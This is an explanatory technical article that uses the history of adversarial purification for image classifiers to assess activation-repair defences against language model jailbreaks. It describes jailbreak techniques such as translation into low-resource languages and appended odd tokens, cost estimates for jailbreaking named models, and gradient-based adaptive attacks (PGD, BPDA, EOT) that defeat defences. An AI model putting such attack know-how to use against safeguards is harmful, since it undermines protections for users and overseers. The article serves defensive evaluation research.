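# What adversarial purification of images teaches about repairing language model activations

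## Background: cleaning images and repairing hidden states

Adversarial purification is a defence for image classifiers, the models that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An attacker can change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. To undo the alteration, a purifier rewrites the picture into something more ordinary before the classifier receives it. The purifier is a generative model, one that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. Researchers have published such defences since at least 2017. Many were reported to be highly robust but lost most of that robustness once attackers took the purifier into account.

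Activation repair is a newer kind of defence that works inside language models. It leaves the user's text unchanged and moves the numbers that the model computes from it toward a region that the designers regard as safe. It resembles image purification closely enough that the record of that older method is a useful guide, but the two settings also differ in ways that could make activation repair easier or harder to break.

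### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same, but the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed from "panda" to "gibbon". A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reproduces the picture with both labels.

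The attack lies in the direction of each shift. Write J(θ, x, y) for the cost that training minimises, which is high when a classifier with parameters θ gives image x a label other than the true label y. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the cost. The attacker moves each value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

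This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass, so it takes very little compute. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times at a smaller size.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small shift is enough. A unit with weights w computes the sum w·x. If the attacker adds ε·sign(w) to the input, every term increases the sum, for a total increase of εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. Each input value changes by only ε, but the effect grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

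The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, which include filters on inputs and outputs as well as refusal training. The narrower sense suits activation repair, which works on the model itself. A jailbreak can make large or obvious changes to the request, such as wrapping it in a story, translating it into a rare language or appending a string of odd-looking tokens.

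Language models vary a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated in July 2026 that $58 of automated searching could produce an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar spread, with the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differing 40-fold for some kinds of request. The institute's testers have still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

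### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that change it step by step. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) sets out the update in two lines. If hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at the start of a layer, the layer computes

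uᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

next hᵢ = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from the token and the tokens before it. The MLP step, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Both steps add to the vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

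This design makes hidden states easy to edit. A defender can change the vector between two layers, and every later layer then works from the changed version, without any change to the model's weights. *TERM* (2026), a recent jailbreak defence, does this at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 32 layers. Cleaning hidden states thoroughly is harder, because by layer 12 attention in the earlier layers has already copied information from each token to later tokens, and editing one token's vector leaves those copies in place. A defender must therefore choose which layer and which token positions to repair, and a bad choice could leave much of the attack intact.

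### A map in front of the model and a map inside it

An undefended classifier f labels an image x by computing f(x). With a purifier g in front, the system computes f(g(x)). *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) uses the same construction and defines the attacker's task as finding an image close to x that the purifier and classifier together mislabel. An image that fools f may well be harmless after g has rewritten it, so attacks built against f alone and then passed through g are much easier to survive than attacks built against f(g(x)). An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the defence and model together.

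A language model can be split at one layer. Let a(x) be the hidden states that the lower layers compute from a prompt x, and let b be the rest of the network. The ordinary model computes b(a(x)), and the model with activation repair computes b(g(a(x))). Here b takes the place of the classifier, and g receives hidden states instead of an image.

Someone attacking an image classifier can directly edit the input to g, but someone attacking a language model through its prompt can only choose words, and so can reach only the hidden states that the lower layers produce from some text. That restriction might protect the repair step, or it might only slow the search for a successful attack.

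The simplest g adds a fixed vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes one by averaging the activations at a fixed token position over prompts that a model should refuse, subtracting the average over benign prompts, and scaling the result to a unit vector r. Replacing h with h + αr, where α > 0 sets the strength, pushes the model toward refusing. Replacing h with h − (h·r)r removes the component along r and pushes it away from refusing. The paper uses these maps to study how refusal works. The first would be a crude defence, since it shifts the activations for harmless prompts exactly as far as those for harmful ones.

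A more selective map requires an estimate of where safe hidden states lie. *TrajGuard* (2026) detects jailbreaks but does not repair them. It fits one distribution to the hidden states of benign instructions and another to those of malicious instructions, then tracks how far the model's state drifts toward the malicious region as it writes its answer. A repair method could use the same two regions and push a drifting state back toward the benign one. "Safe" would then mean "similar to what benign instructions produce", which is narrower than "ordinary", because the hidden states of a model that recognises and refuses a harmful request are also ordinary and need no repair.

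### Measuring a defence

Any robustness figure depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the usual scale for knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the inside of the classifier or the defence, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a white-box attacker can obtain everything, including the weights.

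For images, a perturbation budget limits what the attacker may change. Lee and Kim use a common choice, ε = 8/255, on the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, or about 3%. Without a limit, the attacker's task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

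Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A stronger attack within the same budget can lower robust accuracy, so a published figure is best read as an upper bound on the system's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget.

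Language model studies more often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wants. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version. Take n harmful requests, allow up to K responses to each, and let a judge J mark every response as a success or a failure:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that J marks as a success) / n

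The measured success rate can depend heavily on J. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and recorded a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrase. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was another language model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the three models they tested, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English. The success rate also depends on K. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that some of the "harmful" prompts in these tests are not harmful, so answering them is not a failure.

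A defence is measured by the share of jailbreaks that still work, but the definition of a working jailbreak can make the defence look better than it is. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) counts a jailbreak as stopped if the model's output is benign, truncated, repetitive or incoherent. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but a repair that destroyed the model's ability to write would also score very well. The score therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of how well the model still handles harmless requests, equivalent to clean accuracy for image classifiers. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes such a measure for whole models, combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answers to harmless ones. Its designers point out that otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

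### Four premises

The argument for purification has four premises, which apply to both images and hidden states. The "natural distribution" is the probability distribution of ordinary, unattacked images or hidden states.

1. Attacks move the input away from the natural distribution.
2. A generative model can map it back.
3. The mapping keeps what matters in the input.
4. The attacker cannot steer the mapping.

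*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) stated the first three in nearly this form and offered evidence that attacks move images out of the natural distribution. Its generative model, which assigns a probability to any image and was trained without information about attacks, typically rated adversarial images several orders of magnitude less likely than clean ones. Random noise also lowered the probability but did not damage accuracy comparably, so low probability is evidently not what makes an image adversarial. The attacks in this test targeted only the classifier, so the results describe adversarial images that nobody tried to keep probable.

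The early evidence for activations is weaker. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* reports that hidden states have broadly similar average magnitudes for benign and jailbreak prompts, with small but consistent differences at particular places across the layers. A detector can use these differences, but they don't show that the jailbreak states are improbable, since two groups can differ on average while both stay well within the ordinary range.

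Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. Song and colleagues look for a more probable image within a fixed distance of the input. If that distance is too small, the search cannot get back to the natural distribution, but if it is too large, the result may no longer show the same thing. Nie, Guo and colleagues face a similar tradeoff with DiffPure, the method in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It has to add enough noise to overwhelm the attack without also erasing the features that determine the image's label.

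Images leave some room for a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the content, because the attack changes each pixel by a few brightness steps and the panda is made of much larger features. Hidden states may not, because a repair has to preserve whatever the model needs to continue the text, including names, quantities and the user's intent. A jailbreak written as a story also has no clean original to recover, unlike the doctored panda. The harmful request is part of the content, so a map that removed it would change the meaning of the prompt.

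The fourth premise concerns the attacker's options more than the geometry of the data. Kassis and colleagues argue that a gradient-based attack can directly manipulate the purifier, whereas recent work treats it as a static pre-processor that such an attack can only try to evade. A diffusion purifier is itself a trained network with flaws, and an attacker who computes gradients through f(g(x)) can look for inputs that it purifies incorrectly. If Kassis and colleagues are right, the evidence for the other three premises is much weaker than it seems, because it shows how g handles attacks that ignored g, and robustness depends on the worst input within the budget.

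Each premise therefore needs testing first on images, where attackers have had years to work on it, and then on activations, where the record is much shorter.

### The appeal of purification, and the alternative

Defenders like purification because they can add it without retraining the classifier. Song and colleagues run the purified image through an unmodified classifier and need no knowledge of the attack, so their method can protect a model that is already in use. Nie and colleagues note that developers generally train generative purifiers separately from the classifier and without reference to any threat model. Avoiding retraining could save more for language models, since retraining a large model costs far more than retraining a small image classifier.

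The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. During training, the developer repeatedly generates attacks against the current version of the model and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its attacked copy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on fast-gradient-sign attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly perturbed digits instead left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations deliberately. Lee and Kim note that the developer must choose the attack in advance. According to Nie and colleagues, most such methods defend only against the attack used in training and need more computation than ordinary training. They also concede that purification methods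 before DiffPure usually did worse than adversarial training, particularly against attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

Language models have training-based defences too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) presents one against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model processes. To test it, the researchers trained small attacker models separately against each combination of model and defence. A repair map would also have to withstand attackers trained specifically against it.

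## How image purification works and what was claimed for it

A purifier needs a way to find a more ordinary image and a limit on how far that image may differ from the input. Both depend on the generative model the purifier uses. Researchers have tried several kinds of model since 2017, and the diffusion models that now dominate build on ideas from the earlier ones.

### Purifiers before diffusion models

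Song and colleagues built PixelDefend to raise the probability of an image without changing any colour value by more than a set limit. It uses PixelCNN, a model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability p(x) of the whole image. An exact search for the most probable image would take too much computation, and a standard gradient-based search lowered the probability from most of its random starting points. PixelDefend therefore goes through the image in PixelCNN's order and sets each value to the most probable one within the limit.

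The main claim for PixelDefend was that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of several attacks from 32% to 70%. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, and the purifier by up to 16. The 32% came from an adversarially trained classifier with no purifier, and the 70% from an adversarially trained classifier with PixelDefend in front of it. With an ordinary classifier, PixelDefend reached 46% under attack, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. These attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients nearly vanished as they passed back through the purifier, and the attack returned the original images unchanged.

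Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the received image altogether. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes a generator G that turns a short vector of random numbers, a code c, into an image. It learns by competing with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN searches for the code whose image comes closest to x:

c* = the c that minimises ‖G(c) − x‖²

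The search runs gradient descent from several random codes, and the classifier receives G(c*) instead of x. A generator trained on clean images should be unable to reproduce the attack, so G(c*) should not contain it. Any real detail that G cannot reproduce is also lost, which matters little for the small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing in the tests but could matter a great deal for photographs. Samangouei and colleagues described the defence as effective against both black-box and white-box attacks. They also expected the descent loop to make gradient-based attacks difficult, but adversarial examples can still exist when they are hard to find.

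Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, turned to an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image a number E(x), its energy, which is low for ordinary images. The purifier takes a long series of small steps towards lower energy and adds fresh random noise z at each one:

next x = x − (η/2) · ∇E(x) + √η · z

Here η is the step size. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, gives a different result on every run. In 2021, Yoon, Hwang and Lee used a network that estimates the downhill direction directly. That direction is the gradient of log p(x), called the score, which diffusion models also learn.

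### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model learns the score of noisy images at every noise level, from almost clean to pure noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In DiffPure, Nie and colleagues take a diffusion model trained on clean images and start it partway through this process, from a noisy copy of the received image.

1. **Add noise.** The purifier shrinks the attacked image x_a slightly and adds Gaussian noise z:

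   x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

The time t* runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of noise. At t* = 0, α is 1 and the image is unchanged. As t* rises, α falls towards 0 and noise gradually replaces the image. At α = 0.9, for example, the purifier multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32.

2. **Run the reverse process.** The purifier goes back from t* to 0 in short steps of length Δ:

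   next x = x + (βΔ/2) · [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(βΔ) · z

Here s(x, t) is the network's estimate of the score at noise level t, β is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at that time, and z is fresh noise. Nie and colleagues use Δ = 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.

3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Moderate noise should overwhelm the faint attack but leave the larger outlines visible, so the model can redraw the fine detail using patterns learned from ordinary images.

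### What the two theorems establish

Nie and colleagues support each half of this argument with a theorem. One concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Then

∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

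with equality only when p_t = q_t. In words, adding noise always brings the clean and attacked distributions closer together, until they coincide. The proof, which assumes smooth distributions with thin tails, shows that the divergence falls at a rate of β/2 times the average squared difference between the two scores. A squared difference cannot be negative, so the divergence cannot rise.

The theorem holds for any two distributions that meet these conditions, which limits its use as a defence, because noise also brings pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class. In their example, the data cluster around −1 and 1. A point that starts near 1 can pick up enough noise for the reverse process to carry it to −1, where it looks like normal data but belongs to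 the wrong class.

The other theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x_a − x‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

The quantity γ is half the integral of β from time 0 to t*, so it grows with t*. C_δ depends on the number of pixel values n and on δ, and is always larger than √(2n). C_s is twice the assumed maximum size of the network's score estimate. The distance therefore has three parts, due to the attack, the random noise and the network's corrections, and the last two grow with t*. Nie and colleagues base the tradeoff in choosing t* on both theorems.

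The bound supports only the case for less noise. It is lowest at t* = 0, when the purifier does nothing and the distance equals the size of the attack. The proof treats the network's corrections only as a possible source of error, although they are meant to cancel the noise, so the formula leaves out the benefit of purification. The bound is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the noise term alone exceeds 26 at α = 0.9, while an attack within 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5 if colour values run from −1 to 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether some t* removes the attack and keeps the label.

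### A one-dimensional example

The tradeoff is easiest to see when each "image" is a single number. Suppose that clean images of one class follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the attacker adds d to each of them, which produces N(d, 1). Noising multiplies every number by √α and adds independent noise with variance 1 − α. The variance stays at α + (1 − α) = 1, while the means become 0 and √α · d. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so

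KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = αd²/2

If a second class follows N(D, 1), the divergence between the two classes after noising is αD²/2. Noise shrinks this divergence and the attack's by the same factor α, so it never makes the attack smaller relative to the difference between classes. The defender needs an α low enough to hide the attack but high enough to keep the classes distinguishable, and such an α exists only if d is small compared with D.

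When d = 0.2 and D = 4, the best possible classifier puts its threshold halfway between the classes and, without noise, misclassifies 2.3% of clean inputs. At α = 0.5, the attack's divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the error rate rises to 7.9%. At α = 0.01, the attack is practically undetectable, with a divergence of 0.0002, but the error rate is 42%. If the attacker could set d = D, attacked images of one class would have exactly the same distribution as clean images of the other, and no purifier could separate them.

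This version of the example is too pessimistic about purification, because real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let the clean numbers follow N(0, σ²) instead. Nie and colleagues solve the reverse process exactly for normally distributed data, as a check on their gradient calculations. It follows from their formula that a shift of d in the input moves the purified output, on average, by

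d · ασ² / (1 − α + ασ²)

With α = 0.9, 90% of the shift survives when σ = 1, and about 8% survives when σ = 0.1. The same amount of noise can therefore remove most of an attack along a direction in which natural images barely vary, while preserving most of a difference between classes along a direction in which they vary widely. This defense depends on the first premise, that attacks move images away from the natural distribution. If an attacker instead shifts an image along a direction of wide natural variation, most of the shift survives, and only the perturbation budget limits its size.

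### The results reported for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues needed gradients through every denoising step to attack DiffPure and the classifier together. Storing every step takes memory proportional to the number of steps, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs only constant memory. Since each purification uses different noise, they also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

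They ran these gradients through AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning, and compared the results with published adversarial training methods. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The best classifier of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24%. Nie and colleagues give the gain as 5.44 points, although the difference is 5.40. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the budget was 4/255 and the gains for three classifiers were 3.04, 5.14 and 7.68 points. The largest gain, 43.18% against 35.50%, was for DeiT-S, which is a transformer, like language models.

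DiffPure's advantage on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared when the attack budget limited the overall length of the perturbation to 0.5 instead of limiting each pixel value. Its robust accuracy was 78.58%, compared with 78.32% for the best classifier adversarially trained without extra data. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 test images because the attacks took so much computation. Each figure therefore has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. For the 7.68-point gain, they copied the competitor's score from another paper instead of measuring it on the same images.

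Adversarial training is weakest against kinds of attack absent from the training, and DiffPure's advantage over it was largest there. A classifier trained against per-pixel changes kept 49.0% accuracy under that kind of attack, but only 4.8% when the attacker bent the image slightly instead of recolouring it. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0% against the same two attacks. The defender still has to choose t*, whose best value ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack. As t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, consistent with the one-dimensional example.

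Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with older purifiers using a different attack, BPDA+EOT. BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, substitutes a simpler function for the purifier when computing gradients, so it works even on purifiers that have no usable gradient. The CIFAR-10 scores were 9% for PixelDefend, 54.90% for the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues, 70.01% for that of Yoon and colleagues and 81.40% for DiffPure. On a test of detecting glasses in photographs of faces, DiffPure scored 90.63%, while a purifier that searched for the closest image a GAN could generate, much as Defense-GAN does, scored 10.80%.

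DiffPure kept 89.58% accuracy under attacks computed against the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, about the same as on clean images, so almost the whole drop to 70.64% came from letting the attacker take the purifier into account. Replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one cut robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86% while slightly raising clean accuracy, so much of the measured robustness evidently depended on randomness. The randomness may have removed the attack more thoroughly, or it may only have made a good attack harder to find, which would not be real robustness. DiffPure scored much lower in later tests that used more accurate gradients.

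Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and that it cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Purifiers of 2026

Recent designs try to ease the tradeoff between removing the attack and keeping the content. NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense) adds far more noise than DiffPure and then steers the reverse process back towards the received image. Its target is a point in a random direction from that image, at a random distance between two limits, so the possible targets form a ring around the image. Each reverse step mixes the diffusion model's update with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise declines and stops before the end.

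The ring has an inner edge because a purifier that returns too close to an attacked image restores the attack along with the content. The early stop serves the same purpose, and when Nguyen, Ta and colleagues removed it, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. They also prove that, with suitable settings, the corrected process stays within a chosen distance of its input with high probability. But an attacked image already contains the attack, so the proof does not show that the output is close to the clean original.

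NADD reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet against AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Its designers call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarial training methods in their ImageNet comparison date from 2019 to 2021. The speed gain is clearer, since NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on one H100 chip and DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. On a clean picture, the model's attention goes mostly to patches that resemble the missing one. A small adversarial perturbation redirects it to distant, dissimilar patches, and the reconstruction gets worse. The purifier reverses this by adjusting the image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error L:

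next x = x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L(x)), within a fixed distance of the received image

This is the iterated fast gradient sign attack with a minus sign and a different loss. Dou and colleagues show that reconstruction error and attention distortion both fall over the steps. But an image that is easy to reconstruct may still be misclassified, and their best version adds training with a classification loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under their main attack from 50.57% to 62.13%. The extra training used one particular classifier, which weakens the usual claimed advantage that a purifier is independent of the model it protects, although the purifier still worked with two others.

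All these defences' scores depend heavily on the attack. The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and the WideResNet-28-10 classifier. In the last column, PGD+EOT takes 200 small gradient steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. The adversarial training row shows the strongest adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison by Nguyen, Ta and colleagues.

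| Defence | Clean | BPDA+EOT | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, as first reported | 89.02% | 81.40% | 70.64% | not reported |
| NADD | 90.22% | 85.24% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 93.11% | 85.41% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | not reported | 63.38% | 66.01% |

Both 2026 purifiers comfortably beat adversarial training under AutoAttack but fall behind it under PGD+EOT. Dou and colleagues warn that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences, yet their comparison with adversarial training uses only AutoAttack. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, the fairest comparison uses each defence's lowest score, which is 63.38% for adversarial training, 62.13% for AMRM-Pure and 59.52% for NADD. With 512 test images for each purifier, the gap between the first two is within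 sampling error. The purifiers still lead by about three to six points in clean accuracy.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a third purifier and reports 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against per-pixel attacks, compared with the 42.2% it lists for DiffPure. It tested its own purifier with a deterministic form of BPDA but took the DiffPure figure from another paper, which used a randomised attack. The difference of nearly 26 points may therefore partly reflect the different tests.

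Every attack in the table is a general-purpose method applied to a purifier. Someone who knew that NADD pulls its output back towards the received image could design a perturbation to exploit that pull. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such attacks to future work.

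## Obfuscated gradients: why early tests overstated robustness

An attack may fail on an image because the image has no adversarial example within the budget or because the attack searched badly. Robust accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. Bad searching turned out to explain a large part of the early scores for diffusion purifiers, because the attacks relied on gradients that were missing, noisy or wrong.

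### How a gradient-based test works and how it fails

Most tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. Against a purifier g and a classifier f, each step is

next x = Π[x + a · sign(∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y))]

Here a is the step size and J is again the loss for the true label y. Π moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. After the last step, the tester purifies and classifies the image and records whether the predicted label is still correct.

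PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it can still work with a very inaccurate gradient as long as most of the signs are right. If the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the image. If the gradient is random, PGD changes the image at random within the budget. In both cases the classifier usually still labels the image correctly, and the tester counts it as a success for the defence.

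A toy example shows how a purifier can make an attack fail without protecting the classifier. Suppose an image has one pixel with value x, the purifier rounds x to the nearest tenth, and the classifier gives the wrong label when the rounded value exceeds 0.5. An image with x = 0.44 rounds to 0.4 and gets the right label. Tiny changes in x leave the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But raising x by 0.12 gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and flips the label, so an adversarial example still exists even though PGD failed to find it.

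*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for this effect. Researchers already used "gradient masking" for any defence without useful gradients, including models that lose them during training. The new term applies only to defences whose design necessarily removes useful gradients, whether or not the designers intended that.

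### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A defence "shatters" gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect, either through a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or through numerically unstable arithmetic. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass and a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass.

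A purifier usually returns an image close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximation is then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

In the rounding example, the classifier's score rises with its input, so this gradient points toward higher x. PGD raises x step by step until it passes 0.55 and the label flips. Each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors tend to average out.

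BPDA has to keep the real purifier in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely. BPDA also depends on how well the stand-in matches the purifier. The identity function would be a good stand-in for a repair that moved hidden states only slightly. It is a poor one for a diffusion purifier, which adds noise and redraws the fine detail that contains the attack, so a high score under BPDA is weak evidence that such a purifier is robust.

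### Stochastic gradients and averaging

Against a randomised purifier, an attacker who uses a single run per step follows a direction that may suit only that draw of the noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) targets the average over all draws instead. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[J(f(g(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y)]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by purifying the same image N times and averaging the N gradients. The random error shrinks as 1/√N, so averaging 20 runs leaves about 22% of the error in a single gradient, and averaging 128 leaves about 9%. Under this threat model, the attacker knows the distribution of the defender's noise but not the particular draw the defender will use.

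### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Many purifiers apply a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. The gradient through such a chain is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times as large. The attack that Song and colleagues tried on PixelDefend had already failed because of vanishing gradients.

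For purifiers that run an optimisation loop, Athalye and colleagues proposed a change of variable. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then differentiate f(h(z)) directly, without differentiating through the loop. Defense-GAN suits this approach because its own generator produces such images. In theory, the attack should reduce its accuracy to 0%. In practice, the defence's imperfect search disrupted the ideal attack, and the best result against it left accuracy at 55%.

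A diffusion purifier changes every image it receives, because it adds fresh noise. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes two difficulties in computing gradients through DiffPure. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers at each of many denoising steps, so ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of thousands of layers in memory. The random noise also makes the gradients unstable.

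The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues chose to save memory, gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice the answer depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Gradient checkpointing is an alternative that saves memory by repeating part of the computation:

1. Run the purifier forwards and store only the image after each step, without the network's internal results.
2. Go back to the last step, rerun it from its stored input and keep the internal results this time.
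3. Use them to carry the gradient back across that one step, then delete them.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the received image.

Only one step's internal results are in memory at any time. This requires roughly one extra forward pass. Kang and colleagues report that it used less than a tenth of the memory of ordinary backpropagation, and that memory use did not grow with the number of diffusion steps, apart from the small amount needed for the stored images.

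### The 2018 case study and its warning signs

Athalye and colleagues applied their remedies to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All but one, a detection method, were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits the original papers had set for the attacker.

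PixelDefend was among the defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it without adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 46% to 9%. The adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues kept 47% at nearly the same budget. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in that method, and Madry and colleagues had already run the checks that would have exposed them.

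Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

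The unlimited-budget check is less reliable for language models. With no limit on pixel changes, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack must be faulty. An unlimited attack on a language model could also fail because the repair method reliably leads the model to refuse harmful requests, or because it ruins every answer. The other checks apply to activation repair with little change.

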